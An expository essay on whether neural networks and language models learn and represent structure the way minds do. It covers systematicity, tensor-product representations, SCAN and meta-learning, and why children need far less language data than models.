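If a network is systematic because it builds representations out of parts and processes them according to their structure, Fodor and Pylyshyn would call it a symbol system that happens to be made of units and connections. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma for connectionism, which is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

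Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the point with the VAX, a computer of the time. A VAX's circuits form a network in which activity spreads between simple elements, but nobody would conclude that its programs work by spreading activity. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks might explain how the brain carries out symbolic processes. They also allowed that networks might handle whatever part of thinking consists of statistical inference, but doubted that this part was large.

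The dilemma is persuasive if the implementation is exact. A program gives the same output on any computer that runs it correctly, so a psychologist could ignore the hardware. But if a network only approximates a symbol system, it will sometimes behave differently, and then the symbolic theory will make wrong predictions that a theory of the network could correct. Paul Smolensky took roughly this position, comparing symbolic theories of the mind to Newtonian physics, which closely approximates quantum mechanics in most everyday conditions.

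### Smolensky's tensor products

Smolensky also showed how a network could represent structure. Networks represent things as vectors, which are lists of numbers. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky (2026), explain that adding up the vectors for the words in a sentence does not capture the sentence's structure, because the sum is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

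Smolensky's solution was to give each role in the sentence a vector too. The network combines each word, or filler, with its role by an operation called the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. It then adds the results:

$$\text{sentence}=f_1\otimes r_1+f_2\otimes r_2+\dots$$

Suppose that "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which has its own role, the two sentences become

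$$\text{cats chase dogs: }\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{dogs chase cats: }\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The network can recover the subject by multiplying the matrix by the subject's role vector. For "cats chase dogs", this gives (1, 2), the vector for "cats". With more complicated role vectors, each number in the matrix combines parts of different words' vectors, but the network can still separate the words.

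Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the word "cats" is really present in a written sentence and can have effects, whereas the parts in Smolensky's matrix exist only in the sense that someone could calculate them. They added that nothing forces a network to use tensor products. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several other networks proposed as answers and notes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Smolensky had shown that a network could be systematic, but researchers could not settle whether training would ever make one systematic by designing representations on paper.

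### The present case for a language of thought

Supporters of a language of thought no longer rely only on systematicity. In *The best game in town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum describe six properties such a language should have. Its representations should have separate parts, let the same part fill different roles, and apply predicates to arguments, as "chase" applies to dogs and cats. They should also include logical operators such as "not" and "or", support inference, and have abstract content that is not tied to one of the senses. Quilty-Dunn and his colleagues argue that these properties occur together in adult perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in people's quick, unreflective judgments.

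In some perception experiments, words appear briefly in boxes on a screen. The words vanish, the boxes move, and a picture appears in one of them. People recognize a picture of a fish faster if the word "fish" was in that same box. The visual system therefore seems to keep a record of each moving object, with an abstract label that can match either a word or a picture.

Their evidence for logic comes from a game with four cups. An experimenter hides one reward in cup A or cup B and another in cup C or cup D, then shows that A is empty. Children as young as three tend to choose B, and so do baboons. They may be reasoning "A or B; not A; therefore B". But a learner that only tracked probabilities would make the same choice, because the probability of a reward in B has risen from one half to one, while C and D are still at one half. Any one experiment usually has another explanation, so the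 case depends on how often these properties occur together.

### SCAN

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested whether trained networks are systematic. Their test, SCAN, uses an artificial language with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. A network should translate "jump left" into the actions LTURN JUMP, and "walk twice" into WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks and tested them on commands left out of the training data. The results depended heavily on which commands were left out.

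| Commands left out of training | Best network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The networks did more than memorize commands. One got about 93% of new commands right after training on only 4% of the total. But those new commands were chosen at random, so they closely resembled ones in the training data. In the "jump" test, the networks were trained on "jump" only as a command by itself, but on "run", "walk" and "look" in every combination. They failed almost completely on commands such as "jump twice".

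"Turn left" was much easier for the networks because the action of turning left also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left". They still made strange errors. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong.

After training on eight combinations containing "jump", a network got 38.3% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. Because more examples helped, the shortfall is not clearly a qualitative gap, which more data of the same kind would not close. But a learner that had worked out what "twice" means would need no combinations with "jump". Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in translation. A network whose training data included 1,000 added copies of "I am daxy", with its French translation, correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy".

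The "jump" test may have been unfair, because a word seen only alone could be one that doesn't combine with others, like "hello". Lake and Baroni suspected that people would pass the test easily, but did not test any. A follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), used words that the networks had already practised in combinations and withheld only particular arrangements from training, such as "jump around right". The networks generalized more, but still not as rules would predict. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) got better results on SCAN, including with a new action word, by carefully tuning simple networks. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

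### Practice at combining

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) instead changed the training. They used meta-learning, which trains a system on many small learning tasks, called episodes, so that it becomes better at learning new ones.

In one episode, the network might receive examples in which "dax" means a red circle, "wif" means a green circle, and "wif fep" means three green circles. It also has to interpret "dax fep". To get the correct answer, three red circles, it has to work out from the green circles that "fep" means "three times" and apply that to "dax".

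In the next episode, the meanings are different. "Dax" might now mean blue and "fep" might mean twice. A network that had memorized "dax is red" would get this episode wrong, so memorizing what the words mean does not reduce the loss for long. Reading the meanings off the examples and combining them does. In the notation of Griffiths and colleagues, an ordinary network computes $f(x)$ from a question $x$, while this one computes

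$$f_\theta(x,\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}})$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of examples in the episode. The weights $\theta$ stay the same during the final test, so anything the network learns about the new words comes from reading the examples.

Lake and Baroni also gave 25 people a task of this kind. The participants studied 14 examples in an invented language and then interpreted new phrases. They answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. People's mistakes had patterns. Some people translated word by word, giving one circle for each word, and some kept the order of the words when the rule required reversing it. The network made similar mistakes.

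That similarity is less impressive than it sounds, because Lake and Baroni had put these kinds of mistakes into some of the training answers. The more important result is that a standard transformer, with no built-in component for handling symbols, could combine new words correctly at all. The same method nearly eliminated errors on the "jump" test.

### Did the training supply the answer?

In one sense it did, because a computer program with explicit rules generated the episodes and the correct answers, and the network was trained on exactly the skill that Lake and Baroni later tested. Meta-learning can teach other biases just as well. Griffiths and colleagues describe a network that learns new categories of objects from examples. It learns to group objects by whichever feature the training episodes reward, such as shape or colour. The experiment therefore shows that a network can acquire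 systematicity, but not that networks tend towards it.

Lake and Baroni's experiment still answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They asked what mechanism other than built-in symbols could produce systematic minds, and practice is one possibility. Children get some of this practice when they hear "big" used with dogs, cups and lorries. But nobody reassigns the meanings of their words every few minutes, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary experience would be enough.

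Ordinary text may resemble such training. "Rex" can be a dog in one story and a king in another, and two scientific papers may define the same symbol differently. To predict such text well, a model has to infer meanings from the passage itself. Griffiths and colleagues therefore treat language models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt as a form of meta-learning, even though nobody designed the training episodes.

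Even after meta-learning, Lake and Baroni's network failed completely on SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than it had practised. It also failed on a test that required more deeply nested sentences. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works when a new episode is of the same general kind as the training episodes, even if the particular combination is new. Their network was systematic within those limits, but it was not productive in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

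These limits do not apply to all networks. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got a large language model to score 99.7% on SCAN's longer commands by including examples in its prompt of how to split a command into shorter ones and solve those in order. The model scored about 16% when the examples showed step-by-step reasoning without this splitting. People had devised the splitting, and the model's training data may have included SCAN, which had been public for years. But writing out intermediate steps gives a network something like the pencil and paper in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, so it can reuse a short procedure as often as a long command requires.

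### Do the old signs still point to symbols?

Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, conclude more broadly that people's abilities to combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly from few examples no longer favour symbols as the mechanism of human thought. These abilities were good evidence that the mind uses symbols as long as only symbol systems could do the same, but neural networks now can too, at least to some extent.

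Language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a Shakespearean poem, which is unlikely to have been in their training data. About 67% of the sentences that the early model GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared, and its new sentences were mostly grammatical. Small networks can learn artificial languages from a few examples after suitable meta-learning.

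People are also less systematic than a perfect symbol system. Many people accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because they believe its conclusion. Language models are prone to the same mistake. A program that applied the rules of logic perfectly would not make it, so a symbolic theory of human reasoning needs another component to explain the mistake.

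Griffiths and colleagues still want symbols at Marr's computational level, to describe the problem that a network-like process solves approximately. This would explain why people usually follow the rules but sometimes slip. The explanation requires the approximation to differ from the symbolic system enough to show in behaviour. Otherwise, it faces Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma again.

The argument removes one reason to believe that people think in symbols, but it doesn't show that they don't. Language models are also problematic as evidence because they learned from text that people wrote. If people do think in symbols, a good enough imitator would show the signs of symbolic thought whatever its own mechanism was. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, among which they include natural language, computer code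 and mathematics. But a theory of the mind also has to explain how people created languages and mathematics with no earlier text to learn them from.

Griffiths and colleagues concede several other gaps. Changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request, which resembles the piecemeal behaviour Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. The statistics of the training data can interfere with reasoning. Networks trained on the amount of language a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

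Noam Chomsky objects that networks can learn too much, whereas the 1988 complaint was that they could learn too little. *LLMs and Human Cognition*, a blog post, quotes him as saying that a language model does "exactly as well with impossible systems as with languages" and therefore reveals nothing about language. The post argues that both complaints assume people are born with a particular way of forming and testing hypotheses about language. It also notes that standard transformers cannot learn every possible language, so Chomsky's "exactly" is an overstatement.

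### Symbols inside the network

If researchers cannot use behaviour to decide between symbols and networks, they can look inside a network that behaves as if it used symbols. McCoy, another of Griffiths's co-authors, did this with Smolensky and others. They suspected that trained networks use something like tensor products without being designed to. To test this, they chose fillers and roles for a task, such as words and grammatical positions, and fitted a tensor-product formula to the network's internal vectors. They then replaced those vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still gave the right answers.

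It nearly always did. In their most detailed analysis, they gave OpenAI's model GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. Replacing the model's vectors reduced its accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points.

The researchers could also edit a single part. While GPT-OSS was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the formula's vector for a 3 in that position and added the vector for an 8. This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked about 98% of the time. They also moved "polite" from the object to the subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was about 90%. Like the altered boards in the Othello experiment, these edits show that the model uses the structure.

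Another test bears directly on Fodor and Pylyshyn's fourth premise. If GPT-OSS had unrelated representations for "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object", knowing one would not help predict the other. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the formula without certain pairs of words and roles, then used it to predict the vectors for the missing pairs. Randomly matching three left-over words to three left-over positions would be right one time in six. The formula did substantially better than chance on every task except arithmetic, so for most of these tasks the model represents words and roles as separable parts, as a symbol system would.

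McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, and they cite the edits that failed as evidence. They also trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's vectors. The network succeeded 71% of the time with the real vectors and 96% of the time with the neater versions produced by the formula. These results fit an approximate symbol system, but they might also fit an exact one, because the real vectors probably contain other information that interferes with reconstruction, and an edit may fail because the formula is flawed. The researchers also chose the roles by hand for narrow tasks, so nobody yet knows how much of a model's ordinary conversation has this structure.

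Networks with such orderly representations ought to handle new combinations better than they often do. McCoy and colleagues mention experiments in which networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. They suggest that a network may develop orderly representations only for the combinations in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that stores one vector for each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". But if "queen" had never occurred in the training data, the system could not have learned where to put its vector. If large language models work in a similar way, they would need text that covers a great many combinations.

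## Why children need so much less language than models

Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from much less language, and researchers call this difference the data gap.

### The size of the gap

Children hear between 100,000 and 1 million words a month, according to the psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. He gives 30 to 40 million words as an approximate upper bound by the age of three. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, who add that a 13-year-old may have heard only about 100 million words. The ratio is

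$$\frac{15\ \text{trillion}}{100\ \text{million}}=150{,}000$$

If a three-year-old has heard 40 million words, Llama 3's training text contains 375,000 times as many tokens. That ratio would be about a quarter lower if we counted Llama's text in words. By Frank's figures, the average child hears about 561,000 words a month, and at that rate would need well over a million years to hear as many words as the training text contains.

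These ratios compare the amounts of language behind different abilities. Llama 3 can write computer code and answer questions about tax law, which no three-year-old can do. To find out how much text a model needs to learn what a child learns, researchers have to train models on about as much language as a child receives and test them on the same abilities.

The gap also isn't necessarily qualitative, since a model that needs 100,000 times as much text to learn English has still learned English. But it does count against the idea that children and today's models learn in the same way. It also matters in practice wherever large amounts of data don't exist, as with the baker's sense of dough.

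### The poverty of the stimulus

Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that what children hear is too limited to explain what they learn, which is known as the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. A child hears a finite number of sentences, which are consistent with infinitely many grammars, and adults rarely explain which sentences would be wrong. Yet children who hear quite different sentences end up with much the same grammar. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language, which he called universal grammar.

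English questions are the standard example. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that you form a question by moving the first "is" to the front, or by moving the "is" of the main clause. For "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Chomsky's supporters say that children seldom hear the sentences that would show the first rule is wrong.

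Critics dispute how seldom children hear such sentences. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz found a fair number of them in ordinary texts, and Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that they are too rare in speech to children for children to learn the rule from them. But even if children never heard one, the argument would show only that they prefer one rule to the other for some reason. That is not controversial, because every learner needs an inductive bias. The controversial claim is that this bias is specific to language. A general tendency to group things into nested parts, which might also help with planning a meal or recognizing a face, could favour the correct rule too.

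Nobody builds a grammar into a language model, so if one learned English grammar from the amount of language a child hears, that would be good evidence that a learner doesn't need a bias specific to language.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky's second argument is that language models learn too much. He claims that they learn impossible languages just as well as real ones. An impossible language breaks the constraints that all human languages supposedly obey, for example by having a rule that depends on counting words.

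Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested Chomsky's claim by altering English. In one version, they put the tokens of each sentence in a new random order. In another, they rearranged all sentences with the same number of tokens in the same way. In others, they reversed sentences or moved the marker for a singular or plural verb to four words after the verb. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version and measured its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, so Chomsky's claim was false as he had stated it, at least for this model.

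But some of these comparisons are more informative than others. Reversing a sentence destroys no information, and a perfect predictor would do equally well in either direction, because for any two tokens

$$p(a)\,p(b\mid a)=p(b)\,p(a\mid b)$$

Rearranging text in a way that can be undone makes it no harder for a perfect predictor. If a model finds the rearranged language harder than English, the difficulty comes from the model's own biases. Random shuffling does make text harder to predict, because ten different tokens can appear in about 3.6 million orders and even a perfect predictor could not know which was coming. This is a good reason to object, as *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) does, to using models' slow learning of randomly shuffled text as evidence against Chomsky.

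In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with larger models. The table shows how much higher the models' perplexity was than on the matching version of ordinary English.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for each sentence | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
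| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Verb marker moved four words later | 33% | 13% | 1% |

For the changes that can be undone, the disadvantage shrinks as models get larger, which Jia and colleagues take as support for Chomsky. But their large models had already learned ordinary English before training on the altered versions. Such a model mainly has to work out the rearrangement, whereas an infant would have to learn the whole language. The table therefore doesn't show that a large model trained from scratch would learn these languages easily.

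Even the result for small models is fragile. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained GPT-2 on nine real languages and six altered versions of each. GPT-2 learned the real language more easily in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, it did better on fully reversed sentences than on the real ones. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia text, a different way of dividing text into tokens and some different training settings from the original study. They acknowledge that these choices could have affected the outcome, but argue, reasonably, that a fact about human language should not depend on such details. *Anything Goes?* (2025) got results closer to the original ones within most languages, but it also found that GPT-2 does not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones.

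The altered languages that are hardest for models tend to separate words that help predict each other. In English, such words are usually close together, like "the" and its noun. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which models had more trouble when nearby context was less helpful, even though the language as a whole was no less predictable. A preference for nearby clues would be useful for much besides language, so it is a plausible example of a bias that favours human languages without being specific to them.

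Futrell and Mahowald, who also co-authored the 2024 experiment, point to a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. The participants were adults in a laboratory, and Ziv and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the brain processes possible and impossible rules differently. Still, if people can learn "impossible" rules, a model that learns them is not obviously unlike people. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that language models do not count against innate biases in general, only against the view that the necessary biases must be absolute and specific to language.

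### Networks trained on child-sized data

Since 2023, researchers in the annual BabyLM competition have tried to train good language models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compare the results. The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score close to 90%. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

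For this test, then, the data gap is much smaller than 150,000 to 1. If another tenfold increase in data added another five points, GPT-BERT would reach 90% with fewer than a billion words, less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 3's training text. This is a crude extrapolation from two results.

Models do worse on the constructions that matter most to Chomsky's argument. The PoSH-Bench test covers questions like the one about the barking dog, as well as "wanna", which most speakers accept in "Who do you wanna invite?" but not in "Who do you wanna come?" GPT-2 scored 65% on the test after training on 10 million words. It was barely above chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. By age five, children have heard roughly 50 million words and, according to several studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, handle grammar much as adults do.

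The competition only roughly reproduces the conditions of childhood. The models typically train on the same text several times, and ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of training. Much of the text is also unlike anything a toddler hears. Speech to children made up only about 10% of the training data for the winner of the second competition. But the models also lack the conversation and visual input that children get. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor show that learners need an innate grammar. That seems right, because even if one kind of network fails, other learners without innate grammar might succeed.

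More realistic training data might help models learn from less language. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained small models on transcripts from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, GPT-2 scored 67% on a simple grammar test, compared with an average of 55% for models trained on one family each. GPT-2's scores for how similar words are in meaning had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's judgments. It scored 50% on a test of basic world knowledge, the same as guessing.

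This is weak evidence that speech to children teaches grammar better than it teaches facts about the world, because 2.8 million tokens is only about five months of listening for Frank's average child, and nobody expects a five-month-old to pass a test of world knowledge. Feng and colleagues also trained models on 10 to 200 million words of invented conversations with children, written by GPT-4. These models improved on all four tests as the data grew. The invented conversations may cover more of the world than talk at home does, and GPT-4 was itself trained on much of the internet.

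Transcripts also leave out whatever the child was looking at. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained a network with no innate knowledge of objects or grammar to match video frames with what people were saying at that moment. It could then pick the right picture for a word such as "ball" out of four about 62% of the time, while guessing would score 25%. But its score fell to about 35% on photographs of objects from outside the child's home. The network learned some connections between words and things, mainly for common nouns, from a small part of one child's experience, and people had transcribed the speech for it.

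### Frank's study of accelerating returns

Frank proposes that children need less data partly because they get better at learning as they grow. He analyzed five sets of records covering 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, three from American families and one each from Norway and Japan. At least three times, parents had filled in a checklist of the words their child said. The formula for the probability $P$ that a child says a given word is

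$$P=\frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the difficulty of the word and $\theta$ is the child's ability, which grows with age $t$:

$$\theta(t)=\xi+\kappa\log(t/a_0)+\log H$$

Here $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency at learning, $a_0$ is a reference age of 18 months, and $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month. The important quantity is $\kappa$, which Frank calls acceleration. The odds of saying a word, $P/(1-P)$, equal $e^{\theta-\delta}$, so they are proportional to $t^{\kappa}$. Doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by $2^{\kappa}$.

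If $\kappa$ is 1, doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank treats this as the case where each hour of listening counts the same. His estimates of $\kappa$ for the five sets of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, so doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550 to 10,000. If a 15-month-old has a 1% chance of saying a word, the chance at 30 months is 94% with a $\kappa$ of 10.6, compared with 2% with a $\kappa$ of 1.

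The data clearly favour a high value of $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ fixed at 1, the formula puts the ages at which children learn the words on the checklist anywhere from 5 months to 21 years. Frank also used Norwegian children's earlier checklists to predict a later one. After five checklists, a version of the formula with acceleration predicted the next one better than a version without it for 92% of the children. His estimates changed little when he removed parts of the word list or changed the rules for excluding doubtful records.

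For comparison, Frank trained 180 GPT-2 models on between half a million and 24 million words from recorded conversations with children. He measured how quickly the loss on each word fell as the data grew, and found values of $\kappa$ around 1. The models also followed an ordinary scaling law, in which each proportional increase in data removes the same share of the remaining avoidable loss. By Frank's measure, that share rose as children got older.

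### What the acceleration measures

A high $\kappa$ doesn't necessarily mean that learning speeds up. Suppose a child starts to say each word once she has heard it 500 times. Every hearing counts equally, so her learning isn't speeding up. But the probability that she says any particular word jumps from almost zero to near certainty within days, and the formula would give an enormous $\kappa$. The checklist records only whether a child says a word, so it cannot distinguish a sharp threshold from faster learning.

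This also weakens the comparison with GPT-2. Frank fit the same type of curve to children and models, and the children still had much higher values. But he measured a gradual fall in loss for the models, while for the children he had yes-or-no answers. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed, for language models' arithmetic, that all-or-nothing scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. If Frank had counted a model as knowing a word only when its loss fell below a fixed level, the models' learning might have looked abrupt too.

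Frank's second piece of evidence does not depend on how sharp the change is. He combined his estimates with the frequency of words in speech to children and found that words learned later needed far fewer hearings. This was true within nouns, verbs and other classes of words. For example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo. Part of the difference may come from the checklist, whose designers chose words that toddlers commonly say, so a rare word that takes thousands of hearings would not be on it. But older children do sometimes learn a word almost at once, so some acceleration is likely even if its size is uncertain.

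Growth with age includes more than learning from language. Between 8 and 36 months, children's memory improves, they process speech faster and they gain control of their mouths. They may also start collecting words some time after birth, which would make growth look steeper in a formula that counts age from birth. But the effect of a late start is limited. If useful listening began only at 12 months, a constant rate of learning would look like a $\kappa$ of 3 at 18 months and 2 at 24 months, well below 10.

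Frank acknowledges that his evidence comes from fitting statistical models rather than from changing what children experience. He also notes that parents report the words a child says, so a child who starts talking more may seem to have learned more. The study therefore establishes that spoken vocabulary grows proportionally much faster than experience, but it doesn't establish why.

### Evolution as prior training

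One popular explanation of the data gap is that evolution has already done most of the training. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a new network starts from random weights. On this view, we should compare a child's few years of listening with the short additional training that developers give an already trained model, not with the training that produced it.

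The size of the genome limits this idea. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, for the whole body. The 70 billion weights of a model like the one behind Centaur take up about 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot specify the strength of each one. Evolution also had no text to learn from, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there was no language.

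A genome can supply an inductive bias, which may take very little information to specify. The instruction to reuse the same filter everywhere in an image takes a few lines of computer code, yet it greatly reduces the data that a vision network needs. A genome could likewise specify how regions of the brain connect, what babies pay attention to and how strongly a surprise changes a connection. The human genome, at 750 megabytes, is therefore too small to hold knowledge on the scale of a language model's weights, but it has plenty of room for an innate bias towards certain grammars.

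Developers can imitate an inherited bias by training a network before exposing it to any language. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an initial training stage designed to favour the kind of structure natural language has. Afterwards, the network tended to learn natural language more easily than impossible versions of it. This shows that earlier training can produce such a bias, but not that children have one.

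Languages may also have adapted to children. Ziv and colleagues mention that small differences in how easily people learn something can grow over many generations. If children find one way of forming questions slightly easier, they will get it right more often and pass it on, and the harder way may die out. Each new child then learns a language that earlier children's biases have already shaped, so even weak and quite general biases could lead children to guess right surprisingly often.

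### Core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants begin with several systems of core knowledge about objects, people and other agents, number, and the layout of space. In a 1985 experiment, she and two colleagues showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards towards a box. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box, as if they expected the hidden box to stop it.

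Core knowledge could make words easier to learn. When a parent points at a rabbit and says "rabbit", the word might mean the animal, its ears, its colour or the act of hopping. A child who already divides the scene into solid objects that move as a whole has far fewer meanings to consider. A model trained only on text has to learn from other words that a rabbit is a single thing.

It is less clear that this knowledge is innate, because by five months infants have watched objects for more than a thousand hours. Newly hatched chicks are better evidence, because experimenters can control everything they have seen. Chicks with no experience of hidden objects still search for them in sensible places. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained a network on about 28 hours of simple animated scenes, after which it made larger prediction errors on impossible events, such as an object vanishing, than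 on possible ones. But the researchers had already divided the images into objects, and a version without this help did much worse. The network could learn how objects behave from little data once it had a way to pick them out.

### What children see

Children also take in much more than language. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carry some 2 megabytes a second to the brain:

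$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2\ \text{million}\approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to $6\times10^{13}$ bytes, about half of LeCun's estimate for the data a child receives through the optic nerve. Measured this way, the data gap disappears. The estimate is very rough, since LeCun earlier used a figure for the optic nerve that was ten times higher.

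The bigger problem is that a byte of vision and a byte of text are not equally useful for learning a language. A child lying in a cot sees a scene that barely changes from one second to the next, and most of it is unrelated to what anyone is saying. Adding images to training does not automatically improve a model's language either. In the second BabyLM competition, no entry beat the organizers' own models in the section that allowed images.

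Blind children are a more direct test. They receive almost none of LeCun's 120 trillion bytes, yet they learn to talk fluently, often with only modest early delays. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands, and who understood that other people look with their eyes. Vision therefore cannot be the main reason children need so little language. But blind children still touch things, hear where sounds come from and talk with people who respond to them, so their success doesn't show that language alone would be enough.

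### Learning to learn

Besides maturation, Frank suggests that children use what they have learned to learn more. A child who knows the word "cup" and hears "whisk" while looking at a cup and a whisk will usually take the new word to mean the other object. She learns it from one example because she already knew "cup". A child who knows some grammar can also tell from "she is daxing the soup" that "daxing" is something people do to soup.

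Some experimental evidence supports this. In a study published in 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for groups of objects with the same shape. The children began to apply new names to other objects of the same shape, and outside the laboratory they learned names for objects faster than untrained children did. Only a few children took part, but the researchers had changed the children's experience, which Frank's study could not do.

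Large language models can also use a new word after seeing it once or twice in a prompt, but they typically gain this ability only after training on far more text than a child hears. Meta-learning can produce it with less. In 2025 Wentao Wang and colleagues trained small networks on speech addressed to children, in roughly the amount a child hears, and arranged it so that the networks repeatedly had to learn a word from a few sentences containing it. The networks became about as good at this as a language model trained on vastly more text. Part of the data gap may therefore come from how models are trained. But Wang and colleagues, like Lake and Baroni, had designed the training for exactly the skill they tested.

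## What passive data leave out, and learning by acting

Children learn by acting as well as by watching and listening. A toddler who drops a spoon from her high chair, sees it fall and drops it again is running a small experiment. A language model in its first stage of training learns only from text that people have written, and cannot change anything to find out what happens. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long argued that this matters because observations alone cannot settle some questions about causes, however many a learner collects.

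### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl divides questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. Doing covers interventions, in which someone sets a variable instead of just observing its value. Researchers write $P(Y\mid do(X))$ for the probability of $Y$ after an intervention on $X$, to distinguish it from the ordinary $P(Y\mid X)$. Imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

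A simple example proves that we can't always learn what an action would do just by observing. Suppose two lamps, X and Y, are each on half the time and match 80% of the time. A coin toss might decide whether X is on, with a circuit making Y match X 80% of the time, or the coin toss might decide whether Y is on, with the circuit making X match Y 80% of the time.

| | If X controls Y | If Y controls X |
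|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both lamps off | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only X on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only Y on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Y on after someone switches X on | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last row differs because switching X on by hand overrides the circuit. If Y controls X, Y still depends only on its coin toss. Every sequence of observations is equally probable under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule a billion observations would leave someone who only watches as uncertain as she was at the start. If she instead switched X on ten times and Y came on eight times, the results would favour the first explanation by about 7 to 1.

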